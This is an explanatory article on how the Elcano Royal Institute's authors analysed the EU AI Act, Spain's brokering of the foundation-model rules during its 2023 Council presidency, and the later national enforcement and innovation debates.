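# The Elcano Royal Institute on the EU AI Act and Spain's 2023 Council presidency

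## What is the Elcano Royal Institute, and how did it read the draft AI Act?

The Elcano Royal Institute (Real Instituto Elcano) is a think tank in Madrid that studies international affairs and Spain's place in them. It is a private, non-profit foundation, founded in December 2001 and named after Juan Sebastián Elcano, the navigator who completed the first voyage around the globe. From 2021 onwards it published work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. Negotiators reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, while Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. The presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the country holding it chairs the Council and negotiates on its behalf.

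### Funding and governance

The Elcano Royal Institute gets almost 80% of its annual budget from companies and a little under 20% from the Spanish government, through four ministries, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. When the trustees reviewed the accounts in June 2024, González (2024) reported that institutional patrons provided a significant share of the income.

The government is also represented on Elcano's highest governing body, the Board of Trustees, by the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, culture and the economy. Four former prime ministers and a trustee nominated by the main opposition party sit on the board too. The institute's list of trustees, *Board of Trustees*, also includes the heads of about two dozen companies, including Santander, Telefónica, the defence and technology group Indra, and the Spanish arms of Amazon and IBM. The king is honorary president.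 The board approves the yearly action plan, the budget and the accounts, and it nominates the president and the director.

Several of these trustees had a stake in the AI Act. Amazon and IBM sell AI services, and in 2023 Spain's economy ministry was also its ministry for digital transformation. Elcano describes itself as independent of the government and its corporate funders, but acknowledges that both help run it day to day through the board and the executive committee. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Action Plan 2023* (2023) made adding value to Spain's presidency a key priority for the year. None of this is evidence that a trustee steered any paper, and the papers differ enough to make a common position unlikely, but their authors were working close to the Spanish government.

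Most of the papers are ARIs, Elcano's series of short analyses (around 3,000 words) of current international issues relevant to Spanish policy. Each is signed, and is best read as its author's view alone, because Elcano does not present ARIs as the institute's position. In *Our mission and values*, the Elcano Royal Institute promises a wide range of perspectives from staff experts and a network of outside collaborators. The closest Elcano comes to an institutional view on the AI Act is half a sentence in its dossier *Spanish Presidency of the Council of the EU 2023* (2023), which opens with ten principles from its team of experts. In the fifth, the experts urged Spain to finalise "strategic dossiers such as artificial intelligence", but they offered no opinion on what the law should contain.

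### The 2021 proposal and the road to a law

Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, the commissioners in charge, presented the proposal on 21 April 2021, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence* reported. It took a risk-based approach, in which a system's obligations depend on how dangerous its use is. Two weeks later, Andrés Ortega, a senior associate researcher at Elcano, explained the four risk levels in *Hacia un régimen europeo de control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). The Commission wanted to ban a few uses that contradict EU values, such as social scoring of citizens by public authorities. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, could go on the market only after a conformity assessment, which checks them against requirements on data quality, record-keeping, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.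 Limited-risk systems had to meet disclosure rules, so that a person talking to a chatbot, for example, would know it was a machine. The great majority of systems, such as spam filters, posed minimal risk, and the proposal placed no obligations on them. It did not cover military uses.

A Commission white paper of February 2020 had proposed only two risk levels, high and low, with loose criteria for telling them apart, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had earlier recommended five. Ortega thought the draft Act's four levels were better than two but still crude compared with the German scheme.

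A Commission proposal is a first draft. The Council settles its own version, the European Parliament votes on another, and the two meet in trilogues, closed negotiations with the Commission present, to agree on a common text. Both institutions must approve that text before it becomes law. Because the AI Act is a regulation, it then applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires national laws. The Council reached its position in December 2022 and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, so the negotiators had three different texts, including the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe's *Spain's Council of Ministers gives go-ahead* (2023) dates the first two trilogues to 14 June and 18 July.

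### Elcano's papers on the Act

Elcano published little on the proposal in its first two years. Ortega's paper appears to be the only one from 2021 or 2022 that deals with it directly, and most of the rest came out during the Spanish presidency. In date order, the main texts are:

- 6 May 2021: Ortega's ARI 52/2021, on the Commission's proposal.
- 19 July 2023: ARI 67/2023 by the lawyer Moisés Barrio Andrés, on the Parliament's version.
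- 3 October 2023: Judith Arnal and Raquel Jorge Ricart's *Inteligencia artificial (i)* (2023), ARI 88/2023, the first of a series on AI. It deals with the law's influence abroad and with jobs.
- 27 November 2023: a paper by Jorge Ricart and Pau Álvarez-Aragonés on the geopolitics of generative AI.
- 28 November 2023: *Políticas principales de digitalización durante la presidencia española* (2023), on the AI Act and the EU's Data Act as presidency business.
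- Later: *La Inteligencia Artificial en riesgo en la Unión Europea*, which appears in Elcano's list of publications on *Inteligencia artificial* with a subtitle that blames implementation, and not regulation, for Europe's troubles.

In his early reading, Ortega called the proposal the strictest AI regulation yet put forward and doubted that it would work. The Commission had defined an AI system as software that uses one of the techniques listed in an annex (machine learning, logic-based methods, statistical methods) and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people set. Ortega found this definition unclear and noted that the annex would need repeated updating. He also thought the bans left gaps, since private companies could still score people, subject only to the high-risk rules. He found it hard to believe in a ban on facial recognition in public places, with exceptions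 for the police, while cameras were multiplying in every city. He also questioned whether developers could provide the transparency that the law demanded, since people understood less and less of what went on inside some systems.

Ortega's main objection was that a single AI law is at the wrong level of abstraction, because AI techniques will end up in every piece of software. Existing law has no general statute on databases, only separate rules for consumer credit, medical records and so on. He compared a single AI law to one law for everything to do with cars, from drink-driving and emissions to parking and road tax. He concluded that the draft's rules and definitions would probably be useless within a few years.

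Ortega correctly predicted that agreement would come in 2023 at the earliest. The forecast about definitions also came partly true only two years later, when the Parliament removed the list of techniques. Lawmakers did not accept the larger argument and kept to a single general law. The risk levels partly address that argument, since the heavy duties apply to particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, rather than to AI as such. But they do not settle whether one set of requirements can suit such different uses.

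### Barrio Andrés on the Parliament's text

The second paper on the draft, *Novedades en la tramitación del próximo Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial* (Barrio Andrés, 2023), is closer to a legal briefing and goes through the changes the Parliament made in June 2023. Moisés Barrio Andrés wrote it as an outside contributor to Elcano. He teaches digital law and is a counsel at the Council of State, the Spanish government's senior legal advisory body.

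The Parliament began with the definition of an AI system, adopting 2019 wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and can, for explicit or implicit objectives, generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition no longer relied on an annex of techniques that could go out of date. Barrio Andrés welcomed the longer list of defined terms as good for legal certainty but shared a milder form of Ortega's worry, and thought that some of the new definitions needed more neutral wording if they were to last.

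The draft's scope also grew. Barrio Andrés presented the inclusion of deployers, the organisations that use a system, as new, although the 2021 draft had already placed some duties on users, as Ortega had noted. The earlier focus had been on providers, which develop a system or place it on the market. The law would cover deployers established in the EU, wherever they ran the system, and deployers elsewhere if the output was meant for use in the EU. It would also cover importers, distributors and providers' authorised representatives.

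Barrio Andrés called another addition very significant: six general principles for every system that the law covers.

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

He traced them to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They also follow, almost item by item, the voluntary ethics guidelines that the Commission issued before it proposed any law, so the Parliament was trying to make those guidelines binding.

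The list of prohibited practices, the most disputed part, grew longer. The Parliament wanted to ban real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, which in practice means picking faces out of a crowd. It also wanted to ban the same identification on recorded footage, except where police were pursuing serious crime with a judge's authorisation. The additions also included systems that estimate a person's risk of committing an offence and systems that infer emotions in policing, border management, workplaces and schools. Much of this survived in some form. La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain regulates artificial intelligence* (2026) lists eight prohibitions in the Act as agreed, including predictive surveillance, emotion recognition and real-time identification.

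The high-risk list also grew to include some of the systems that large social networks use to recommend content. Providers of high-risk systems faced heavier requirements. For example, the people overseeing such a system had to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Parliament also wrote rules for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Those rules became the hardest issue of the Spanish presidency.

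Fines went from three levels to four. For companies, each ceiling is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The final Act went back to three levels:

| Breach | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €30m or 6% | €40m or 7% | €35m or 7% |
| Other duties | €20m or 4% | €20m or 4%; €10m or 2% for lesser duties | €15m or 3% |
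| Wrong or misleading information to authorities | €10m or 2% | €5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1% |

The final Act kept the Parliament's higher percentage for prohibited practices and lowered only the fixed sum. This makes no difference to companies with worldwide turnover above about €570 million, because 7% of their turnover exceeds both €35 million and €40 million. For breaches of other duties, the final Act sets lower maximum fines than the Parliament's upper tier. The Parliament would also have barred companies from shifting fines onto business partners by contract, and would have given people a right to complain to a supervisory authority. Barrio Andrés singled out the right to complain as especially important.

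Overall, Barrio Andrés judged the amended text prudent, well considered and proportionate. He thought it put people at its centre and balanced regulation with innovation. The paper gives little argument for this. It mostly describes the amendments, and it doesn't estimate what compliance would cost a company or compare the Act with a lighter law, so "proportionate" rests on his legal judgement. Ortega had worried about that cost, arguing that European firms are smaller than American or Chinese ones and have fewer staff to spare for proving compliance.

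Barrio Andrés developed his criticism, which concerned enforcement, more fully than his praise. He expected the trilogues to focus on the high-risk list and biometric identification, while the details of how the law would be enforced had received relatively little discussion. The three drafts differed widely on this. Unlike the Commission and the Council, the Parliament wanted to concentrate supervision in one public agency per member state and give a larger role to a coordinating office at EU level. All three institutions aimed at public supervision of AI, but in his view none had committed enough to the mechanism to guarantee its success. The role of civil liability (who pays when an AI system causes harm) was also undecided. He wrote that, whatever systems the EU finally banned or regulated, the law's success would depend on a well-designed enforcement structure that fitted in with the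 other regulators.

### The enforcement warning and the Spanish case

Spain ought to be a favourable case for supervision under the Act, because it started first. On 22 August 2023, a month after the paper appeared, the Council of Ministers approved the statute of AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. The AI Act was still under negotiation, and according to Agence Europe no other member state had set up such a body.

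The agency existed but could not impose fines under the Act. In Spain, a law must define offences, penalties and procedure, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), but the government had created AESIA's statute by royal decree. The Council of Ministers did not approve the necessary bill and send it to Congress until 26 May 2026, 33 months after AESIA's statute and nearly two years after the AI Act entered into force. The same day, the digital minister, Óscar López, called Spain the most advanced country in the world in regulating AI.

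The bill makes AESIA the main supervisor among several. ECIJA's *The Government approves the draft Organic Act on the responsible use* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the model as decentralised. AESIA covers areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and is the single contact point for European bodies. Data protection authorities, the judiciary's governing council, the Bank of Spain and the securities and insurance regulators supervise the systems closest to their own fields. This differs from the single agency that the Parliament had in mind in 2023. It brings in the existing regulators, as Barrio Andrés had wanted, but creates more boundaries between their responsibilities to manage. Anyone may file a complaint through a window that AESIA runs, and AESIA has ten working days to pass it to the right authority, but the complainant does not become a party to any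 penalty case that follows.

Two of the bill's provisions directly affect how strong enforcement will be. The first would make AESIA a public body with full organisational and functional independence within six months, which suggests that AESIA, attached to a ministry since its creation, does not have that independence yet. The Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently. The second provision sets fines. It matches the Act's maximum of €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices and sets €15 million or 3% for failing to report a serious incident. But according to ECIJA's table, a provider that sells a high-risk system without any conformity assessment would face at most €7.5 million or 1%, although the Act allows up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of providers' duties.

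The bill's latest recorded step is the committee stage. The Bureau of Congress referred it to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation on 8 June 2026, and the period for amendments was to run until 30 June. The Congreso de los Diputados' August dossier on the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) still describes it as a bill. According to the dossier, Spain was not the only country with legislation pending. Germany passed its implementing law on 28 July 2026, but France's provisions were still going through parliament, Italy had a general AI law from 2025 but only a draft decree on its authorities' powers, and Ireland had named its authorities in 2025 while the bill to create its AI office dated from June 2026.

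This record gives qualified support to Barrio Andrés's warning that the drafts did too little to secure supervision. The final Act left each state to name its authorities and write its own penalty procedure, and several states took two years or more to do so. It is harder to say how much of Spain's delay comes from the Act's design and how much from Spanish politics, since Germany worked from the same regulation and finished earlier. The late laws also don't show how well the supervisors will work once they have their powers.

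Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the Act's main list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (ECIJA, 2026). It also gave the EU's AI Office, a body inside the Commission, exclusive supervision of some of the most important systems, including those on very large platforms. Both changes take some pressure off national agencies. But the Act's original eight prohibitions already apply, and the regulation adds two more from 2 December 2026, on non-consensual intimate imagery and on child sexual abuse material. Until the Spanish bill becomes law, AESIA can find a breach of a prohibition but has no penalty scale under which to fine the company responsible.

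## How did Spain broker the rules for foundation models, and how did Elcano judge the result?

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for foundation models. It based a system's duties on its intended use, whatever model ran inside it, according to *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), a guide to the Act by the law firm CMS. But a foundation model has no single intended use, since the same one can draft advertisements, summarise medical notes and sort CVs. Its developer could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules, while a small company that built a recruitment tool on the model had to meet all of them.

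The Council had not closed this gap when ministers adopted their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their text mentioned general-purpose AI but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to it. In October 2023, Arnal and Jorge Ricart wrote for the Real Instituto Elcano that the launch of a powerful generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) had made the Council's position outdated. This was awkward for Spain because the presidency has to negotiate from that position.

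The Parliament settled its own text half a year later and had time to react. It voted on 14 June 2023, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the law firm Pérez-Llorca (2024). According to Barrio Andrés, developers of foundation models would have to register them in an EU database, run risk-management and quality-management systems, and limit and record energy use. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés (2023) explained in *The geopolitics of Generative AI* that these duties added two layers to the general ones for all AI systems. The layer for foundation models applied equally to a small laboratory's model and to the most powerful one on the market.

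Elcano gave Spain little guidance on any of this. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Ten principles for Spain’s Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2023) listed the AI Act among several unfinished laws that mattered both for competitiveness and for security and fundamental rights. It did not mention foundation models or suggest what Spain should do if those aims conflicted. Elcano's experts gave more useful advice on negotiating. They thought Spain was good at working through shifting alliances and should use that skill on files where member states had no common position. They also warned that the snap election in July could draw EU business into the domestic campaign.

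### Spain's tiered plan and its opponents

In October the presidency proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models than for the rest. It also wanted to end the exemption for open-source models, whose code is freely available, as Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

On 7 November Spain added a plan for supervision, which Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises. The Commission alone would investigate and enforce model developers' compliance with certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It could demand access to a model, order the developer to comply and impose sanctions. It would have to test high-impact models with red teams, who play the part of attackers. Most other supervision under the draft fell to national authorities,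 so the plan shifted considerable power to Brussels.

France and Germany, joined by Italy, argued that the law should address the risk of AI systems and not regulate the models themselves. By late November the three governments wanted a code of conduct to replace the rules in the text, with no EU sanctions at first, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

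Their objection has some merit, because a model does harm only when somebody uses it, and rules on the model also burden developers whose customers do nothing dangerous. The main reply is that the company that builds the recruitment tool must document its data and accuracy, but the model's developer has much of the information it needs to do so. The Parliament's negotiators were open to a code, but only alongside a legal duty to pass on technical information so that companies further down the chain could comply. The German think tank cep also argued that a few dominant firms under pressure to release products quickly would not follow a code strictly enough to keep models safe.

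France, Germany and Italy also needed only one more country to block the law. A law of this kind needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and blocking it takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. The three countries together have almost half.

At a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency told the Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, a retreat from its own October plan. Spain, as chair, probably could not offer what three of the largest member states refused, though it may also have been saving a concession for the last round. MEPs, meanwhile, had moved towards Spain's original design. They now wanted basic duties for all models, and binding rules on testing, evaluation and cybersecurity for those with systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm.

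Elcano published Jorge-Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés's paper on the same day, two weeks after it first appeared in a joint publication by a network of think tanks. They wrote that Spain was pushing to treat generative AI as both an economic opportunity and a matter of fundamental rights, and that generative AI's place in the Act was not yet clear. Their passage on the Act covers the Parliament's three layers but leaves out Spain's tiers and the objections from France, Germany and Italy, so readers would not have learned from it that the talks were stuck.

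On 1 December the member states' ambassadors approved a revised mandate, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. Four days later Carme Artigas told EU telecoms ministers that the Council had aligned its positions and had enough flexibility to talk to the Parliament. Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023) still described foundation models as the main obstacle.

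### The final trilogue

Artigas negotiated for the Council. She had been Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI since the post was created in January 2020. She negotiated with the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, and Commissioner Breton was also present.

The session opened at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and broke off at 1pm the next day, Agence Europe reported. The negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in those 22 hours. They came back at 9am on Friday to discuss prohibited practices and national security, and finished shortly before midnight.

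In *Del Reglamento Europeo de la IA hacia la necesaria gobernanza global* (Artigas, 2024), Artigas describes 38 hours of talks, the first 27 without a break or sleep. Agence Europe reported a total of about 37 hours, which matches its clock times, but those times rule out a 27-hour opening session, so she probably misremembered the second figure. She says the pressure came from public opinion, industry lobbies, people who wanted so much protection that it would limit innovation, and people who wanted no regulation at all. She believed that if Spain failed to get a deal, there would probably never be one.

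That last claim is hard to test. Time was short, because European elections were due in June 2024 and only Belgium's presidency remained before them. But Belgium would have had some weeks to try again, and the three institutions had already agreed on much of the text.

Artigas does not mention France, Germany or Italy. The voluntary codes she criticises are international ones, such as the G7's code of conduct for generative AI, which she calls valuable but insufficient. Eleven days before the deal, the Council, her own side in the negotiations, was telling the Parliament it would accept nothing stronger than codes for foundation models. She took part in the talks and has an achievement to defend, and her article does not explain how the Council moved from that position to binding rules.

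### The rules for general-purpose models

The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* points out that the final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". The Act sets two levels of duties for them.

All providers must keep technical documentation up to date, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, test it against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against intrusion, and report serious incidents and the model's energy efficiency. Open-source models are exempt from some of the first set of obligations, unless they carry systemic risk. Providers can still use codes of practice to show that they comply until the EU publishes technical standards.

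| | Parliament, June 2023 | Spain, October and November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most foundation models | Full set of binding duties | Lighter duties | Code of conduct | Documentation, copyright, training summary |
| Most capable models | The same duties | Stricter duties, red-teaming | Code of conduct | Also evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
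| Enforcement | Mainly national authorities | Commission | No sanctions at first | AI Office in the Commission |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. This figure is a total, although Agence Europe described it as a measure of computing speed. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days, and a cluster half that size would take twice as long.

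A common approximation makes it possible to check a model against the threshold:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

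- With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴. This is below the threshold, so only the basic duties apply.
- With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵. This is almost four times the threshold, so the stricter duties apply as well.

At 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the line at around 111 billion parameters.

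This test is attractive because a developer can calculate the result before training starts. But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with less of it. The Act partly allows for this. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Artigas counted such updating powers among the deal's strengths. If used, they would also partly answer Ortega's 2021 complaint that the Act's definitions would soon be useless.

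The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to de Marcos Fernández (2024) in *Una doble historia de la inteligencia artificial*. It entered into force that August. The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The deal of May 2026 (Euronews, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were at the centre of the original proposal. As a result, the rules on general-purpose models, which nearly sank the negotiations, took effect more than two years before the high-risk duties are due to. As of December 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, too short a time to judge it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and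 Zwitter, 2024) had argued that the law's success would depend on effective enforcement.

### Who won, and what critics found missing

Agence Europe wrote that the Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed". That is right about the choice between binding rules and codes, but the structure of the rules owes more to Spain. The Parliament first wanted the same heavy duties for every foundation model. The deal has two tiers and enforcement by the Commission, much as the presidency had proposed in October and November. France, Germany and Italy lost the main argument, but they kept codes in a supporting role, and most models escaped the heavier duties.

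The Council did better on security. The Parliament gave up its full ban on real-time biometric identification and accepted exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks and for finding victims or suspects of listed serious crimes. Police can also use a high-risk tool in an emergency before it has passed its conformity assessment. The Parliament may have conceded on policing in return for getting its way on foundation models. The order of the sessions is consistent with such a trade, but none of the negotiators' public statements confirms it.

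At the press conference, Artigas said that the text had "no loopholes" that would undermine fundamental rights. The digital rights group Access Now disagreed in *Human rights protections…with exceptions*. Its main complaint was that the deal lets a developer avoid the duties for high-risk uses by showing that its system poses no significant risk. The Commission's proposal had applied those duties in full to every use on the high-risk list. Access Now said that industry and governments had lobbied for the change against the advice of the Parliament's own legal service. Fortune (2023) reported that an industry association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple welcomed the provision but complained that the deal as a whole was rushed.

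Aida Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute saw a second loophole for large companies. In Social Europe's *The AI Act*, she pointed to the lower fine caps for small firms and start-ups, which could tempt a big company to hand its riskiest projects to a start-up. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for a big company and whichever is lower for a small one. A start-up with €2 million in turnover would risk at most €140,000.

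The scheme would be harder to carry out than this suggests. EU rules on company size generally count a subsidiary together with its parent, so the start-up would have to be truly independent. A large company that then sold a high-risk system under its own name would take on the provider's duties. The lower caps also do not apply to providers of general-purpose models, whose fines the Act sets separately. Her criticism is therefore stronger for risky applications than for the foundation models Spain had spent the autumn negotiating over. The filter looks like the more serious weakness, because developers make the first judgement about their own systems.

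Some of this criticism came before the text was finished. The December deal was a political agreement, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* noted that negotiators still had to settle the precise wording. France said it would keep pressing for a text that preserved the capacity to innovate.

### Elcano's assessment

Elcano published its review of the presidency, *Balance de la quinta Presidencia española del Consejo de la Unión Europea* (García Llorente, 2024), on 10 January 2024. In it, the Elcano researcher Raquel García Llorente judged that Spain had done the job well, keeping a good legislative pace and reaching compromises on sensitive files, both among member states and with the Parliament. Her examples were the agreement on the world's first AI legislation, the migration pact and progress on green industry laws. She also thought Spain had influenced relations with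 Latin America, helped by the first summit between the EU and the region's states since 2015.

Her criticism was mostly about Spain's domestic politics. She thought the election did little damage, because a presidency is largely technical work and Spain's civil servants could do it well. The harm came when Spanish parties brought their domestic disputes into EU institutions. The prime minister left the Latin America summit early for a campaign rally, and the government asked the EU to make Catalan, Galician and Basque official languages as part of its coalition talks. She was also disappointed by Spain's flagship paper on open strategic autonomy, the aim of depending less on others while staying open to trade. EU leaders did not mention the idea in the declaration they adopted at Granada in October.

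García Llorente gives the AI Act one clause, counting the agreement as a success without discussing what it contains, how Spain reached it or who opposed it. One of her themes is that larger states set the terms of important debates, and she cites the reform of the EU's fiscal rules, where a Franco-German deal was decisive. On foundation models, Italy sided with France and Germany, but the outcome was still close to Spain's October plan. She could have cited this as stronger evidence of Spanish influence than the number of files closed, although the Parliament's refusal to give way probably mattered as much as anything Spain did.

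Elcano appears to have published no paper devoted to the December deal. The closest is the April 2024 Spanish edition of its generative AI paper, *La geopolítica de la Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés, 2024). It refers to Spain's presidency in the past tense but still describes the Parliament's three layers as the current proposal. It also says that the place of generative AI in the Act remains to be seen, although the Parliament had approved the final text the month before.

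## Did Elcano's authors think regulation would hold back innovation?

The people who wrote about the AI Act for Elcano in 2023 disagreed about how much damage rules could do, but none argued that Europe should leave AI unregulated. Two of Elcano's researchers thought the choice between regulation and innovation was a false one. A paper that Elcano published with two trade associations treated badly designed rules as a real threat to European companies.

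### Two views from 2023

Writing for the Real Instituto Elcano in October 2023, Judith Arnal and Raquel Jorge Ricart objected to the common jibe that the United States invented AI, China copied it and the EU regulated it. They called it unfair because it assumes that regulation and innovation exclude each other. They thought regulating first had given the EU an advantage, at least among democracies, and gave data protection as an example. The EU has recognised the privacy rules of countries such as Japan and Uruguay as adequate, so companies can send personal data there from Europe without further safeguards.

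The example is about the EU's influence abroad, though, and is little help in judging whether the rules lead European companies to build more or fewer AI products. Arnal and Jorge Ricart offered no evidence on that. The gap matters because they argued that ageing economies need AI to raise productivity, citing an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that automation could add between 0.2% and 3.3% a year from 2023 to 2040. If those numbers are roughly right, rules that slowed adoption even a little would be expensive. Arnal and Jorge Ricart thought AI needed a sound legal framework to develop well, but they did not weigh that benefit against the cost of complying.

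Adigital's *Key policies for digitalization during the Spanish Presidency* (September 2023) gives the more worried view. The Real Instituto Elcano published it in Spanish on 28 November. It summarises two workshops that Elcano, DIGITALEUROPE and Adigital held in May and June 2023 with EU and Spanish institutions, experts and companies. The three organisations supported the AI Act in principle and wanted an "ambitious and balanced compromise", but they urged caution about regulating such a fast-moving technology rigidly. They did not want the law to burden start-ups with disproportionate responsibilities, administrative obstacles and bureaucratic procedures, or to weaken large companies' capacity to innovate.

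DIGITALEUROPE represents the technology industry in Brussels and Adigital represents digital companies in Spain, so both had members who would have to pay for compliance. This doesn't make the warning wrong, since companies are well placed to know what compliance costs them. But the paper contains no cost figures, although it asks for an assessment of how regulation affects innovation. It is also much vaguer about the AI Act than about the Data Act, the EU law on sharing data, where it lists four problems:

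- whether the law covers raw data
- how to prevent misuse of shared data
- how to compensate companies that have invested in collecting data
- what limits to put on sharing with governments

For the AI Act it names no article or amendment, so it is hard to know which responsibilities the three organisations considered disproportionate.

The paper does not mention foundation models either, although they were the main dispute in the trilogues by the time Elcano published it. Its warning about rigid rules was more relevant to that dispute than to almost any other issue still open.

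The two positions are partly compatible, because someone can deny that regulation always harms innovation and still think that a particular duty would. Deciding between them would require comparing the costs of specific duties with their benefits, and neither paper includes that comparison.

### Regulation as a substitute for industry

A third Elcano publication, Hafied's (2023) *Innovar o morir, la UE ante el desafío industrial y tecnológico* ("Innovate or die"), came closer to explaining why Europe regulates so much. It offered a roadmap for the Spanish presidency on industry and technology, with one short paragraph on the AI Act. According to Hafied, Europe had failed to produce its own digital giants and responded with more and more rules on data, platforms and, finally, AI. He wrote that one could see this as disguised protectionism, a charge Barack Obama had made in 2015. He also reported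 that some critics thought Europe was responding with legislation because it lacked a ChatGPT.

If this is right, heavy regulation is more a result of Europe's weakness in technology than a cause of it. Hafied mainly complained that the EU's response was too defensive. The United States and China were backing their industries with public money and protection, while the EU relied on regulation and on screening foreign investment and subsidies. When the EU did spend, it divided the money into many small grants. He cited an estimate that the first Horizon research programme funded 27,800 grants with €51.7 billion, which is less than €2 million each, while emerging technologies often need far more capital.

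The EU rules that Hafied saw as at odds with industrial policy were those on mergers. His main example was the Commission's refusal in 2019 to let Siemens and Alstom combine their rail businesses. France and Germany had wanted the merger to create a European rival to China's CRRC. He concluded that Europe needed a sustained effort on innovation and a better coordinated industrial response. It follows from his argument that a lighter AI Act would do little to close the gap, though he did not say so.

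### What the investment figures show

In April 2024, Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés published Elcano's starkest figures on Europe's lag, using data from 2023. Since 2019, investors had put about $22 billion of venture capital (money for young, risky companies) into generative AI. European start-ups received about $1 billion of it, or 5%, and American ones about $20 billion. OpenAI alone widens the gap by at least $8 billion, but Europe's share would still be small without it.

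The AI Act's duties could not have caused this, because none applied in 2023. Regulation may still have had some effect, since investors may have held back in anticipation of the AI Act, and the EU's general data protection law had applied since 2018. But Hafied traced the wider gap to the 1990s, when American productivity grew faster than Europe's as businesses adopted digital technology.

His figures on venture capital also show large differences between countries that share the same EU rules:

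| Country | Venture capital raised in 2021, % of GDP | EU member |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.63 | No |
| Estonia | 0.37 | Yes |
| Finland | 0.32 | Yes |
| France | 0.12 | Yes |
| Germany | 0.11 | Yes |
| Spain | 0.11 | Yes |
| Switzerland | 0.09 | No |
| Italy | 0.02 | Yes |

Relative to the size of their economies, Estonia raised more than three times as much capital as Germany, and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, raised less than either. A few big deals can change a small country's figure a lot, so the ranking is not precise. Still, EU law can't explain differences between countries that all apply it, and something else must account for a good part of Europe's shortage of capital.

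Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés blamed an underdeveloped venture-capital culture and Europe's weakness at turning research into products. They also cited the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who said that Europe was not even in the running for the bronze medal in AI. Lee's list of what Europe lacked included venture-backed entrepreneurs, large internet and mobile companies, and public support, but not lighter regulation.

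The same authors did treat rules as a burden in China. They expected generative AI companies to be more dynamic in the United States, partly because Chinese companies faced more and more rules and checks on content and had seen the government crack down on big technology firms from late 2020. They didn't ask whether rules could have a similar but milder effect in Europe. Their own data also make the Chinese case less clear-cut. In the first half of 2023, 22 generative AI start-ups received funding in China, against 21 in the United States and four in the United Kingdom, although the American start-ups raised more money in total.

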